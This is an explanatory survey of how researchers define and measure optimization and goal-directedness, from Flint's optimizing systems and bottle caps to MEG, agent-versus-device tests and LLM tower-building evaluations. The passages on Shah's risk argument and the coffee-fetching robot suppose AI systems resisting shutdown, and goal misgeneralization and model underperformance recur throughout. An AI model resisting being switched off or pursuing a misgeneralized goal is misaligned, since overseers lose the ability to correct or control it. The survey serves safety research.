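Flint's tree grows in a sealed region 100 metres on each side. Most ways of arranging the atoms in that region would give a thin haze of gas, and only a tiny fraction would give a living tree. The basin of attraction contains every arrangement with a viable tree or seed, and the target set contains those where the tree has reached full size. If you cut off a branch, the tree will end up a different shape but will still reach full size. It can even grow a new trunk if you cut it down at the base.

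A satellite fails the test because a push puts it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back. Billiard balls fail because, if you move one while they are all bouncing around, they come to rest in a different arrangement.

In comments that a colleague posted under the essay, a researcher at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory showed that these verdicts depend on the choice of target and of what belongs to the system. Thin air slows a low satellite, so from many different orbits it ends up as burned debris on the ground. If that outcome is the target set, the satellite is like the ball in the valley. If the system includes thrusters that correct the orbit, the satellite passes the test with its original orbit as the target.

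### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint compares optimizing systems on three scales. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. Duality is how clearly we can separate the part that optimizes from the part being optimized. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target set without stopping it from being an optimizing system.

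Robustness is hard to express as a single number. Altair (2023), in *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, considered measuring how much the result changes as we vary each feature of the starting state. But changes in a particle's position and momentum have different units, so there may be no meaningful way to compare their sizes.

A robot moving a vase has high duality because the robot is clearly the part that optimizes and the vase is the part it acts on, while a tree has no duality. Flint considers whether the tree's DNA might be the optimizing part but rejects the idea, because DNA does nothing without the cell's machinery and damaging it in a few cells barely affects the tree's growth. Altair suggested looking for the optimizing part by changing one region at a time and seeing which changes ruin the result. But changing a region outside the optimizing part can also ruin the result. For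 example, adding an asteroid on a collision course would stop the robot, even though the empty space where we put the asteroid wasn't part of the robot.

Flint at first associated duality with a fragile optimizer acting on an object that tolerates disturbance. In the discussion, Wentworth objected that a well-built AI should survive the loss of a server or a corrupted disk and would still be distinct from the world it acts on. Flint agreed that fragility was a poor test of duality and added that engineers should want an AI that recovers from damage to its machinery.

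The square-root program is easy to retarget. If you change the 2 in its slope formula to a 3, it will calculate √3. You can retarget the vase robot by changing the destination in its memory. To make a ball roll somewhere else, you would have to reshape the valley. The tree is in between, because giving it leaves of a different shape would mean editing the genes in all its cells at once.

The two key collectors may differ on this scale even when they pick up the same keys. An engineer could make the planner count chests instead, but the reflex agent's tendency to collect keys might be spread over thousands of parameters.

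### A cap that keeps the water in

The bottle cap is the best-known hard case for outcome measures. Filan, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, credits the example to a conversation with Demski. Filan was worried that programmers might unknowingly train a network that contained an optimizer, and wanted a definition they could check against the code before running it. Under one candidate definition, a system optimizes something if there is much more of it than there would be if the system were absent or behaved randomly. A capped bottle keeps its water much better than an uncapped one, so the cap would be optimizing for water in the bottle, but Filan considers it just a rigid object that some optimizer designed.

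The cap gets an enormous score if we measure improbability alone. Suppose the bottle holds half a litre of water and stands in a chamber 1,000 times its size, and our baseline is that each water molecule could be anywhere in the chamber. Each of the roughly 1.7 × 10^25 molecules in the bottle then contributes about 10 bits, for a total of about 1.7 × 10^26 bits. Yudkowsky also requires that no simpler explanation work equally well. This rules out the cap as an optimizer, because "a rigid object of this shape" explains everything it does.

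Filan was uncomfortable with that escape, because an optimizer could be complicated, imperfect and completely predictable from its code. The second counterexample is therefore a liver, which is hard to describe simply. Filan would earn nothing without a working liver, and it is hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would earn much more. Yet it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimizing Filan's bank balance. A commenter suggested that the cap and the liver are products of other optimizers, and that the definition might work if it only identified things "downstream" of an optimizer. Filan answered that the Earth's crust would then be downstream of an optimizer for the number of Holiday Inns.

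Flint excludes the cap because its target set, all the arrangements with the water inside, is no smaller than its basin of attraction, and because the cap does nothing to bring back a molecule moved outside the bottle. Flint thinks we should ask only whether the person with the liver and the economy together form an optimizing system, which they do, because asking whether the liver is the part that optimizes is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Filan replied that a liver probably is an optimizer, since it keeps the body's chemistry steady, but that the question had been whether it optimizes income. Flint's approach doesn't answer that question.

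The third approach compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), also by Altair, scores a change by subtracting the optimization power of the starting state from that of the final state. A molecule that starts in the bottle and stays there scores 10 − 10 = 0. In *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, Altair then subtracts the average score of a set of other starting conditions, so the result depends on which set we choose. If the set consists of open bottles left for a long time, the molecule usually drifts out and loses about 10 bits, so the capped bottle scores about 10 bits. If the set consists of capped bottles with the molecule in various places, the molecule stays inside or outside, wherever it started, so the average is zero and the cap also scores zero.

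A commenter on Altair's draft thought the bottle cap's real failing was its lack of robustness, since it wouldn't keep the water in if its surroundings changed. Another, on Filan's post, imagined a superintelligent cap with manufacturing arms that was determined to stay on its bottle. It would behave differently from an ordinary cap only if somebody tried to remove it.

That seems the best of the three treatments, and it doesn't depend on Flint's choice of basin. The Johns Hopkins researcher found that choice arbitrary, because we could equally consider every arrangement of the water in the room. With an ordinary cap, water outside the bottle would stay there, but with a cap that let molecules in and never out, all the water would eventually collect in the bottle, making it an optimizing system.

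### Where the disorder goes

A one-way cap would do the same job as Maxwell's demon, an imaginary doorkeeper that sorts gas molecules onto one side of a box. Daniel C explains in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* that the demon can't erase the information about where each molecule started, because the basic laws of physics are reversible and two different arrangements of all the particles can never turn into the same arrangement. The demon can release that information into the surroundings as waste heat or store it in its own memory. If it already knows where the molecules are, it can use that knowledge to sort them without creating more disorder elsewhere.

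This is a problem for Flint, who requires the system to be closed. No closed system can go from many configurations to few if we count every atom. When a ball comes to rest at the bottom of a valley, friction has warmed the ground, and the exact motion of the atoms there depends on where the ball started. Flint recognized that any sealed system eventually runs down, and proposed assuming an outside power supply or judging the system only up to some fixed time. The time limit doesn't solve the problem, because reversibility applies from the first moment. Counting only certain features, such as the position of the ball, and letting the disorder go into the others does solve it. Daniel C therefore holds that an agent can only ever optimize part of the world.

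### A world made of cells

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2021) applies Flint's ideas to a world without this difficulty. The Game of Life takes place on an infinite grid of cells, each live or dead. A cell is live at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are live now, or if it is live itself and exactly two of them are. Many different starting boards can therefore lead to the same later board.

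Agents and their surroundings consist of the same cells, which means that nothing in the rules separates them. Krakovna and Kumar therefore define an operation that places a pattern p, the would-be agent, on a board c, its context. For a set of contexts C and a set of target boards P, they say that

p is robust for P within C if, for every c in C, the board with p placed in c eventually reaches P

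The basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts for which this holds. The definition has no separate term for disturbances during a run, but a context can contain the cause of one, such as a moving pattern that will hit p after 50 steps.

Each of Flint's examples has a counterpart on the grid. The bottle cap corresponds to a block, a square of four live cells that stays as it is until something hits it. The satellite corresponds to a glider, which travels diagonally and doesn't return to its path if something deflects it. The ball in the valley corresponds to an eater, a pattern that destroys gliders arriving along certain paths and then restores itself. For the ball with a robot, Krakovna and Kumar imagine an eater that moves around looking for things to consume.

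The block is slightly less inert than the comparison suggests. A commenter pointed out that it recovers if you delete any one of its four cells, although a single live cell placed next to it can destroy it. The intact block and its four damaged versions all lead to the same result, so if we count those five boards as the basin, the block is an extremely weak optimizing system. Most larger patterns are fragile, and the same commenter said nobody knew at the time whether any pattern could recover from a change to any single cell.

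Krakovna and Kumar call a pattern retargetable if small changes to it produce patterns that are robust for other targets. For example, you can rotate a gun that fires gliders so that it fires into a different quarter of the board. You can also build a Turing machine, a simple general-purpose computer, out of live cells and retarget it by changing the input on its tape. This suggested to them that retargetability and robustness may conflict, because the machine's surroundings might happen to cause a small change that redirects it.

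They originally classed the empty board as an optimizing system because a few stray cells placed on it soon die out. They withdrew the example after realizing that stray cells also die out in the empty space around any finite pattern, so every such pattern would qualify. Their definition alone doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't require the target to be small. They considered measuring the target's size by the number of boards in it, the number of live cells or the length of the shortest program that describes it, and left the choice open.

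### How small is small?

In reply to a commenter, Flint proposed measuring the degree of optimization by the size of the target set relative to the basin of attraction. We can write this ratio in bits:

log₂ (size of basin / size of target set)

This is the optimization power of reaching the target when the baseline treats every configuration in the basin as equally likely. Flint's definition also requires an optimizing system to recover from disturbances, but measuring its strength this way brings back the problem of choosing a baseline.

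A program that keeps setting an 8-digit binary variable to zero scores 8 bits, because 256 possible values lead to one. If the variable has 64 digits, the program scores 64 bits, although setting it to zero is no harder. The commenter who raised this case added that you could make any system look as powerful as you liked by attaching dummy variables and resetting them all at every step. Another commenter gave the example of a metal bar, whose temperature evens out from almost any starting pattern and does so again if you heat one end.

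Flint treats the universe, which is moving towards maximum disorder, as a borderline case. Nearly all its possible configurations are already close to that state, so the target set is almost as large as the basin. Flint therefore calls the universe at most an extremely weak optimizing system. The Johns Hopkins researcher concluded instead that a system which gets nearly everything into its target must be a strong optimizer.

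Some goals have no target set. A commenter gave the example of wanting to travel as fast as possible, where a higher speed is always possible, and suggested replacing the target set with a utility function that tends to rise. Flint worried that we could then call anything an optimizing system by choosing a utility function that fitted whatever it did. The commenter also pointed out that the size of a disturbance is as unclear as the size of a target. Flicking a switch is a tiny physical change, but it can make a powerful AI inert. To explain why that should count as a large disturbance, we seem to need to know already which part is doing the optimizing. The commenter preferred to define optimization by the computation a system performs.

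These difficulties are less serious when an evaluator compares two agents in the same set of mazes, because both face the same configuration space and target. The evaluator can count the mazes in which each agent collects all the keys, then move some keys during the run and count again.

### Learning, and solving in one step

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, argued in a review of Flint's essay that the definition isn't new and leaves out the most important property of AI. Dynamical systems theory already calls a target set that draws in its surroundings an attractor. Kosoy also considered the clause about disturbance redundant, since a system that is still in its basin after a disturbance is still heading for the target. That is correct for a single disturbance, but a ball that someone kicks every second may stay in the valley without ever settling at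 the bottom.

Kosoy's main objection is that agency is optimization plus learning: an agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing which one it is in. Without the learning requirement, a study of dangerous optimization would have to cover pandemics, because bacteria optimize for infection, and runaway global warming, which optimizes for a higher temperature. Both call for very different remedies than a misbehaving AI does. Kosoy also noted that Flint claims some optimizing systems aren't agents, but illustrates this with a tree and never with an AI.

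Flint had conceded much of this when a commenter asked about a black hole in the middle of a galaxy. The black hole qualifies as an optimizing system although it doesn't meaningfully respond to obstacles, and Flint took this to show that the definition wasn't yet a good account of agency. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, Altair deliberately accepts such cases. Altair expects the really dangerous AIs to be agents, but wants to understand the broader category first. The wiki page *Defining optimization*, from a research group working on agent foundations, also counts attractors as a boring kind of optimizer. It still lists the bottle cap as a difficult case and reports that no formal definition is generally accepted.

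Krakovna and Kumar's version partly agrees with Kosoy's view, because it requires the same pattern to succeed in a large set of contexts, each of which is a different world. But an eater succeeds in many contexts without learning anything about them. Requiring learning could exclude too much if the aim is to predict goal misgeneralization. The reflex agent learns nothing while it runs, yet it keeps collecting keys in mazes it has never seen.

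Wentworth objected that Flint's definition needs time to pass. For example, a program can find the lowest point of x² − 6x + 10 by working out the slope, 2x − 6, setting it to zero and solving for x = 3. It never has an estimate that gets closer to the answer, and if you overwrite its working halfway through, it will probably give the wrong result. Flint asked why it mattered that the definition involved time. Wentworth answered that the problem of finding a function's highest or lowest value doesn't involve time, so it would be surprising if solving it had to.

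Another commenter suggested using the computer's initial state as the starting point, so that running the program would trace a path through the computer's configurations. Wentworth replied that the initial states might not overlap with the target set, whereas Flint's definition requires the target set to lie inside the basin. Wentworth also described programs that solve the small parts of a problem by repeated improvement and then combine the results in a single step. In an AI that worked like this, Flint's test might pick out the small solvers, and making their objectives safe might not make the whole AI safe.

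The objection shows that some programs optimize in the ordinary sense of the word without passing Flint's test. The objection matters less for an agent in a maze. Even if the agent calculates each move in one step, it makes many moves, so we can move it partway through and see whether it gets back on course.

### An argument for AI risk without motives

Rohin Shah, who later worked on the goal misgeneralization experiments, used Flint's definition to restate the argument that advanced AI could be dangerous. Shah defined a task as an environment and a target set that people would find interesting, such as the states with a finished chair. An object solves the task if adding it to the environment creates an optimizing system for that target set. It performs better if the system reaches the target set faster or withstands more disturbance, and it is more general if it solves more tasks and a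 wider variety of them. An optimizing AI is a program that solves at least one such task. Shah noticed that this definition includes accounting software, because the software and its user form an optimizing system for correct accounts. He suggested also requiring the system to withstand changes in what the user does.

The argument is that as optimizing AIs become more general, people will use them for more economically valuable tasks. The AIs will also withstand more kinds of disturbance, possibly including attempts to switch them off. We might then be unable to stop a powerful optimizing system whose target set isn't the one we wanted. Shah expects that to go badly because human values are fragile, meaning that a target that leaves out part of what we care about can be very bad for us.

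The weakest step is from general robustness to robustness against being switched off. Flint's robot can get a ball past all sorts of obstacles, but one flipped bit can disable it, so a system can be very robust in some respects and fragile in others. Two considerations support Shah's step. Flint remarks that engineers should want AIs that recover from damage to their own machinery, and such an AI might also recover from a deliberate shutdown. People will also want AIs to deal with obstacles nobody foresaw, and a person reaching for the switch could be one of them. Neither consideration makes the step certain, and Shah said only that it was possible.

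Shah also used these terms to argue that deep learning would produce mesa-optimizers if it produced human-level AI at all. Training a network separately on every task would take far too much data, because each network would have to learn from scratch how the world works. So if deep learning reached human level, it would do so by producing a system that could itself solve many tasks. The argument doesn't require the system to search internally or represent an objective, which Shah counted as an advantage. It also leaves largely open which target such a system would have.

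Shah couldn't use Flint's definition to express intent alignment, the property of an AI that is trying to do what its user wants, because the definition refers only to configurations and to where a system goes from them. Shah gave the example of locking puppies in cages, which Shah could do but wouldn't. An observer who looked only at Shah's behaviour couldn't tell unwillingness from inability. Flint suggested that an intent-aligned AI might be one that reaches the user's goal in benign environments but perhaps not after unlikely mistakes, and then admitted that this missed the point of looking inside the AI to understand its goals.

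The same gap appears when we describe goal misgeneralization. If an agent trained to open chests starts hoarding keys, Flint's terms let us say that the agent and its maze now have a different target set, but not that the agent can still open chests and is doing something else. Retargetability partly fills this gap. Shah and colleagues count the agent as still capable of opening chests if a little tuning would make it do so again, and in that case a small change can retarget it.

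## Predicting behaviour better by assuming a goal

Flint's definition describes where a system ends up, but not what it is trying to do. We can talk about goals without looking inside the system if we treat them as aids to prediction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. We suppose that a person, animal or machine has certain beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. If this predicts its behaviour well, we are justified in saying that it has those goals.

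The main alternative to the intentional stance is the physical stance, which predicts behaviour from the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the two using examples from Dennett. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, but supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. The intentional stance works much better for the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. The network plays at a high level even without AlphaGo's search through future moves, so a reflex policy can have a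 goal in Dennett's sense.

For safety, we mostly want predictions about situations that haven't come up yet. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* therefore counts a system as goal-directed if we can predict what it will do in new circumstances by assuming it has some goal. For example, if a robot's goal is to fetch coffee, we can predict that it will resist being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. "Carry out this exact policy" doesn't count as a goal, since we could attribute a goal like that to any system.

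### How well a goal predicts a mouse

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned Dennett's idea into a number they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Their example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. Cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right, and the mouse observes which before it moves. Suppose it goes to the cheese 80% of the time.

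We first choose a utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The mouse's average utility is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Next, for each average utility a mouse could achieve, we find the most random behaviour (the one with the highest entropy) that achieves it. This lets us assume a level of success and as little else as possible. For example, a mouse would average 0.6 if it got the cheese 80% of the time on both sides, or if it always got it on the left and got it 60% of the time on the right. The first behaviour is more random, so we use it as the model for 0.6.

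We then look for the model that best predicts the real mouse, which we measure by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's moves. The 80% model scores

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50

A model that goes to the cheese 90% of the time scores −0.54. A model that always goes to the cheese scores minus infinity, because it gives zero probability to moves that the mouse makes a fifth of the time. The method needs a model for every level of success because, if we compared the mouse only with a perfect agent, a single mistake would rule out the goal.

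Finally, we subtract the score for guessing at random, ln ½ = −0.69, which gives 0.19 nats. A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the perfect model predicts every move and the result is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats, or exactly one bit.

When a system makes several decisions, we add up the gains:

MEG = max over m of E[Σ (ln m(a | s) − ln 1/n)]

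Here m is one of the most random policies for the chosen utility function, m(a | s) is the probability it gives to action a in situation s, and n is the number of actions available. The average is over what the real system does. If the whole situation is visible at each step, these policies have a simple form:

m(a | s) = e^(βQ(a, s)) / Σ e^(βQ(a′, s))

Q is the value of an action, assuming later choices are equally imperfect, and β measures competence. At β = 0 the policy is completely random, and as β grows it approaches the best possible policy. The 80% mouse has β = ln 2. A computer finds the right β by raising it when the real system gets more utility than the model and lowering it when the system gets less, until their utilities are equal.

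### What the score guarantees

MacDermott and colleagues proved three properties of MEG. The first is that multiplying the utility function by any nonzero number, or adding a constant to it, leaves MEG unchanged. A measure that fixed β at 1 wouldn't have this property. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the average log probability would be −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.018 with doubled ones, so changing the units would make the mouse seem more goal-directed.

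Second, MEG is never negative and never exceeds the sum of ln n over all the decisions. A completely random policy scores 0. A policy reaches the maximum if it is the only one that achieves the highest possible utility. If several policies are equally good, following one of them is weaker evidence of a goal. The maximum also grows with the number of decisions, so a mouse that makes ten perfect binary choices can score 6.9 nats. The higher score reflects more evidence of a goal and doesn't imply that the mouse wants the cheese more strongly.

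The third property is that MEG is zero if the system's decisions can't affect the utility. Every policy then achieves the same average utility, so the only model left is the completely random one.

Because the first property lets us multiply the utilities by −1, a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69 nats for getting cheese, the same as one that always finds it. Optimization power, by contrast, gives 0 bits to a process that always produces the worst outcome. MacDermott and colleagues treat the two mice alike because neither result is likely to be an accident, and they note that we could make the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance. An evaluator would want to notice an AI that reliably brought about the opposite of what people wanted, but would need the sign of the score as well as its size to distinguish it from an AI that reliably brought about what they did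 want.

If we don't know the utility function, we can try many and keep the one with the highest MEG. We can also limit the search to functions of particular variables, such as the number of keys an agent holds. This limit matters because every policy that never randomizes has the maximum MEG for some utility function of its own actions. For example, it wouldn't be informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the exact text it produces.

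Another theorem is that if an agent can affect a final outcome only through some intermediate state, it is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate state as towards the final outcome. Suppose that one chest in a maze opens at the end of the game for every key the agent holds. An agent that wants open chests will score at least as high on goal-directedness towards keys as towards chests. An evaluator can therefore detect a goal early by looking at the steps towards it, but can't tell from the score whether the agent wants keys for their own sake.

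### Experiments beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent has to get from one top corner to the other without stepping onto the cliff along the top edge. On 30% of moves, wind pushes the agent a square closer to the cliff.

The first experiment measured MEG for agents that made random moves some of the time. For the environment's own reward, MEG fell from 2.4 nats with 10% random moves to 0.2 with 50%. When a neural network was free to fit any utility function over the squares, the figures were 26.1 and 2.9. The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is probably because the models in MEG make most of their mistakes where mistakes lose little reward, while these agents were as likely to move randomly beside the cliff as anywhere else. An agent can therefore get a low score for its true goal because its mistakes don't follow the pattern that MEG assumes.

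In the second experiment the agents were optimal. As the goal region grew from one square to four, MEG for the true reward was 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 nats. The general fall makes sense, since success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal. With a fitted utility function, the scores stayed between 32.1 and 35.4, because the agents always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal than the true one predicted their moves better. Someone who relied on the fitted goal might wrongly expect such an agent to be lost if those squares disappeared. For the one-square goal, the fitted function scored 34.3, less than the true reward's 37.8, so the fitting process probably missed a better function. MacDermott and colleagues warn that this process guarantees only a lower bound.

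The paper lists other limits of MEG. Computing it requires running different policies in the environment, so recordings of behaviour aren't enough. The calculation may also be infeasible for large systems. A low score may mean only that nobody measured the variable relevant to the system's goal. The score describes behaviour in the conditions tested, and may not hold after a distribution shift.

### Agents and devices

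MEG compares a goal only with random guessing, so it gives the maximum score to Yudkowsky's coin that always lands heads. Orseau and colleagues had already built a comparison with goal-free descriptions into their measure. They call a system a device if we describe it by how it responds to inputs, and an agent if we describe it by what it optimizes. They give each description a prior probability of one half and apply Bayes' rule:

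P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

One test used a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The device description assumes that the triangle reacts only to its last move and the square in front of it. The agent description assumes that it is heading for any one of the balloons, with some mistakes. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each path's probability under each description, so a lower number means a better prediction.

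| Path of the triangle | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The difference of 6.9 nats for the triangle that goes straight to a balloon means odds of more than 900 to 1 that it is an agent. The triangle that switches balloons counts as an agent only if we allow agents to change their goals occasionally. If we assume a single fixed goal, its path takes 92.1 nats to encode, and the device description predicts it better.

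These results depend on which descriptions the observer considers. The wall-follower couldn't be classified as wanting to avoid walls, because the four available goals were all balloons. The reflex agent from the key maze, which steps towards any key it can see, might well be classified as an agent here, because the devices react only to the square in front of them. If we allowed devices that could see further, it might be classified as a device instead, even if its behaviour stayed the same. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the probability subjective.

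Another problem is that if every possible program counts as a device, one of those devices contains a general-purpose planner and a goal. Describing a system as an agent can therefore never shorten the description by more than the length of that planner. Orseau and colleagues suggested penalizing programs that take a long time to run, which would include devices that plan.

### Beating randomly drawn programs

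Kosoy's measure of goal-directedness compares a policy with programs drawn at random, where shorter programs are more likely to come up:

g = −log₂ P(a random program does at least as well)

This is the formula for optimization power with programs in place of outcomes. For example, if about one random program in 2^200 would collect at least as many keys as a given agent, the agent scores 200 bits. Kosoy also accounts for the goal's complexity. An early version required the policy to be more complex than its goal and its assumptions about the world combined, and used the difference as the score. Inventing a goal to fit exactly what a system does therefore adds almost nothing to its score, as with Yudkowsky's coin tosses. *PreDCA* describes how Kosoy would use the measure to identify an AI's user and infer the user's goals.

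If following walls and grabbing visible keys is simple enough, a short program can match the behaviour of both key collectors in the training mazes. Both then get low scores, no matter how much planning the planner does.

A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, an overview of Kosoy's research programme, raised a related worry about a later version of the measure. A program that is plainly an agent might get a low score, because explicit optimization algorithms can be very short. For example, a program that lists every route through a maze and takes the best one needs only a few lines. Kosoy's early version could penalize computing time as well as program length, so that a brute-force search through all strings of n bits added about the same penalty as n more bits of program. This would reduce the problem, but the score would then depend on how heavily we weight computing time.

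### Ability and effort

An agent may fail to open chests because it can't, or because it is doing something else. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these cases by measuring how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

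In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure the blocks any number of times, with a typical error of 10%. With five blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair averages 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 17.3 cm, but its towers average 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is its actual gain over a random pair divided by the gain it could achieve, which is 1.5/2.3, or 0.65. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has.

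Everitt and colleagues tested each skill separately to find out what a model could do. They asked the model only to estimate a block's height, recorded its errors, and simulated how tall its towers would be if it made errors of that size and then always chose the pair of blocks that seemed best. In other tasks, the model divided blocks into two towers of similar height, or built the towers while the environment sometimes replaced its action with a random one or showed it an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, using three, four or five blocks and 30 random seeds for each task.

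Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified tower but did no better than other models when they also had to plan it, which lowered their scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Far stronger models have since replaced all eight, so the method is now more interesting than the ranking.

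When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the same subtasks one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than on the undivided task. This suggests that the drop wasn't due to longer conversations, though language models often do worse as a conversation grows. The models also ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, and in a similar order when the researchers knocked down a half-built tower and recorded whether the model rebuilt it. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

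The method assumes that a model uses its full ability on the small tasks. If the model underperforms there too, the method will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. The method also considers only the goal in the prompt. As Everitt and colleagues point out, developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, and such a model might stop measuring to finish sooner.

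Measuring MEG for more than one goal can help identify goal misgeneralization. Suppose an agent shows that it can open chests in a maze with one key and one chest, but neglects the chests in a maze full of keys. Its goal-directedness towards chests is low, but so is that of an agent that wanders aimlessly. Measuring MEG for keys would distinguish the two, because it would be high only for the agent that was pursuing keys. Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B a similar test, using a grid with two equally short routes to the goal and a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. If we treat this as a single choice between two routes, its MEG for the key is only 0.06 nats, so the key had only a weak influence on its choice.

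### Whether goal-directedness is in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from a system's internals. Their first examples are variations on the mouse example. If there is no cheese, every way of moving is equally good at getting cheese, so they conclude that any system is goal-directed towards anything it can't influence. MEG is zero in this case, but they reply that zero is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true only in the sense that none of them provides evidence of a goal, and we would have to put cheese in the grid to find out whether the mouse wants it.

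In another variation, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how we set up the model. But if utility depends only on ending up in the black hole, the mouse's MEG score is zero, even if we draw its choice as a cause of where it ends up. Every policy has the same utility, so the only model of the mouse's behaviour is the random one.

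Their objection about the precision of goals is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or cheese before nightfall. We can separate some of these goals by experiments such as swapping the cheese for bread, but others will always fit everything we have seen. In mazes with few keys, for example, the same behaviour fits both wanting keys and wanting chests. So behaviour can't identify a single goal. But two observers who choose the same utility function and the same mazes will still calculate the same score, so the objection doesn't show that the score for a given goal is arbitrary.

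Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. Each mouse's best move may depend on what the other will do, which depends on what the first will do, and working this out quickly becomes infeasible. This difficulty arises in finding what each mouse should do while the other is also adapting. If the second mouse is a trained network that no longer changes, we can treat it as part of the first mouse's surroundings and calculate MEG as before. The score may change with a different second mouse, and the calculation may take a lot of computation, but neither makes the score subjective.

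Rajcic and Søgaard's main example of measurement from the inside is *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024), which defines a goal-directed policy as one that is close to optimal for many sparse reward functions, meaning functions that give reward in only a few situations. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe it, the method trains a classifier on networks' internal activity to recognize which networks learned from sparse rewards. They object that different networks can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms, so a classifier that works on some may fail on others. They also point out that part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese internally.

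Both points are reasons for caution about probes. The yellow-seeking mouse is also a good example of goal misgeneralization, which an evaluator could expose by putting a yellow sponge in the grid. The example therefore supports combining inspection with tests of behaviour, as Arghal and colleagues did.

Rajcic and Søgaard's experiment is less convincing. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two classification tasks, then trained a second classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. It did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks don't encode goals directly. But the weights could still encode goals in a way this classifier couldn't detect, as they acknowledge. They used raw weights, whereas the method they criticize uses internal activity, and Arghal and colleagues did recover some of a model's planned moves from its internal activity. Giving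 the networks examples from both tasks and seeing which they get right would also be an easier way to tell them apart. If a network does equally well on both, there may be no difference in its "goal" to find.

Their last argument comes from Dennett. If a goal is just a useful way to predict behaviour, several attributions can be equally good, and we measure how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. Orseau and colleagues would agree, since the subtitle of their paper calls their definition of agency relative. But speed is also relative, because it depends on what we measure it against, and it still isn't a matter of opinion. Once an evaluator has chosen a goal and test conditions, how well the goal predicts the system's behaviour is a matter of fact.

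Instead of a score, Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching groups of agents in realistic simulations for features such as persistence, without assuming that the agents have goals. They admit that people may later use AI in ways the simulations don't cover. Observers would also have to decide what the agents were persisting at, and they could disagree about that just as they could about what the mouse wants.

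## Optimization defined as internal search

A goal-directedness score is limited by the goals the evaluator thinks to test. If a system stored its own goal, the evaluator could look it up instead of guessing. This might be possible for what Hubinger and colleagues call an optimizer, a system that searches internally through a space of options for those that score high on an objective function it represents explicitly.

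A car's route planner meets every part of the definition. Its options are the routes to your destination, and its objective is a short travel time. It calculates the travel time for the routes it considers and picks one based on those times. The options can also be single outputs, strategies or whole policies. A training algorithm therefore counts as an optimizer, since it searches through settings of a network's parameters for ones with low error. An image classifier produced by this training usually doesn't count, even though training has optimized it to make few mistakes.

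Hubinger and colleagues define optimization by the algorithm a system runs, not by its behaviour, partly to avoid counting a bottle cap as an optimizer. A system's behavioral objective, in their terms, is what an observer would infer from its actions using a perfect version of inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for working out rewards from behaviour. Under this definition, even a brick has a behavioral objective, which is to act exactly as it does. They expect a searching system's behavioral objective to be more informative because the system chooses its actions by a single standard. But they present this as an assumption, and say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives.

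### Optimizers that training produces

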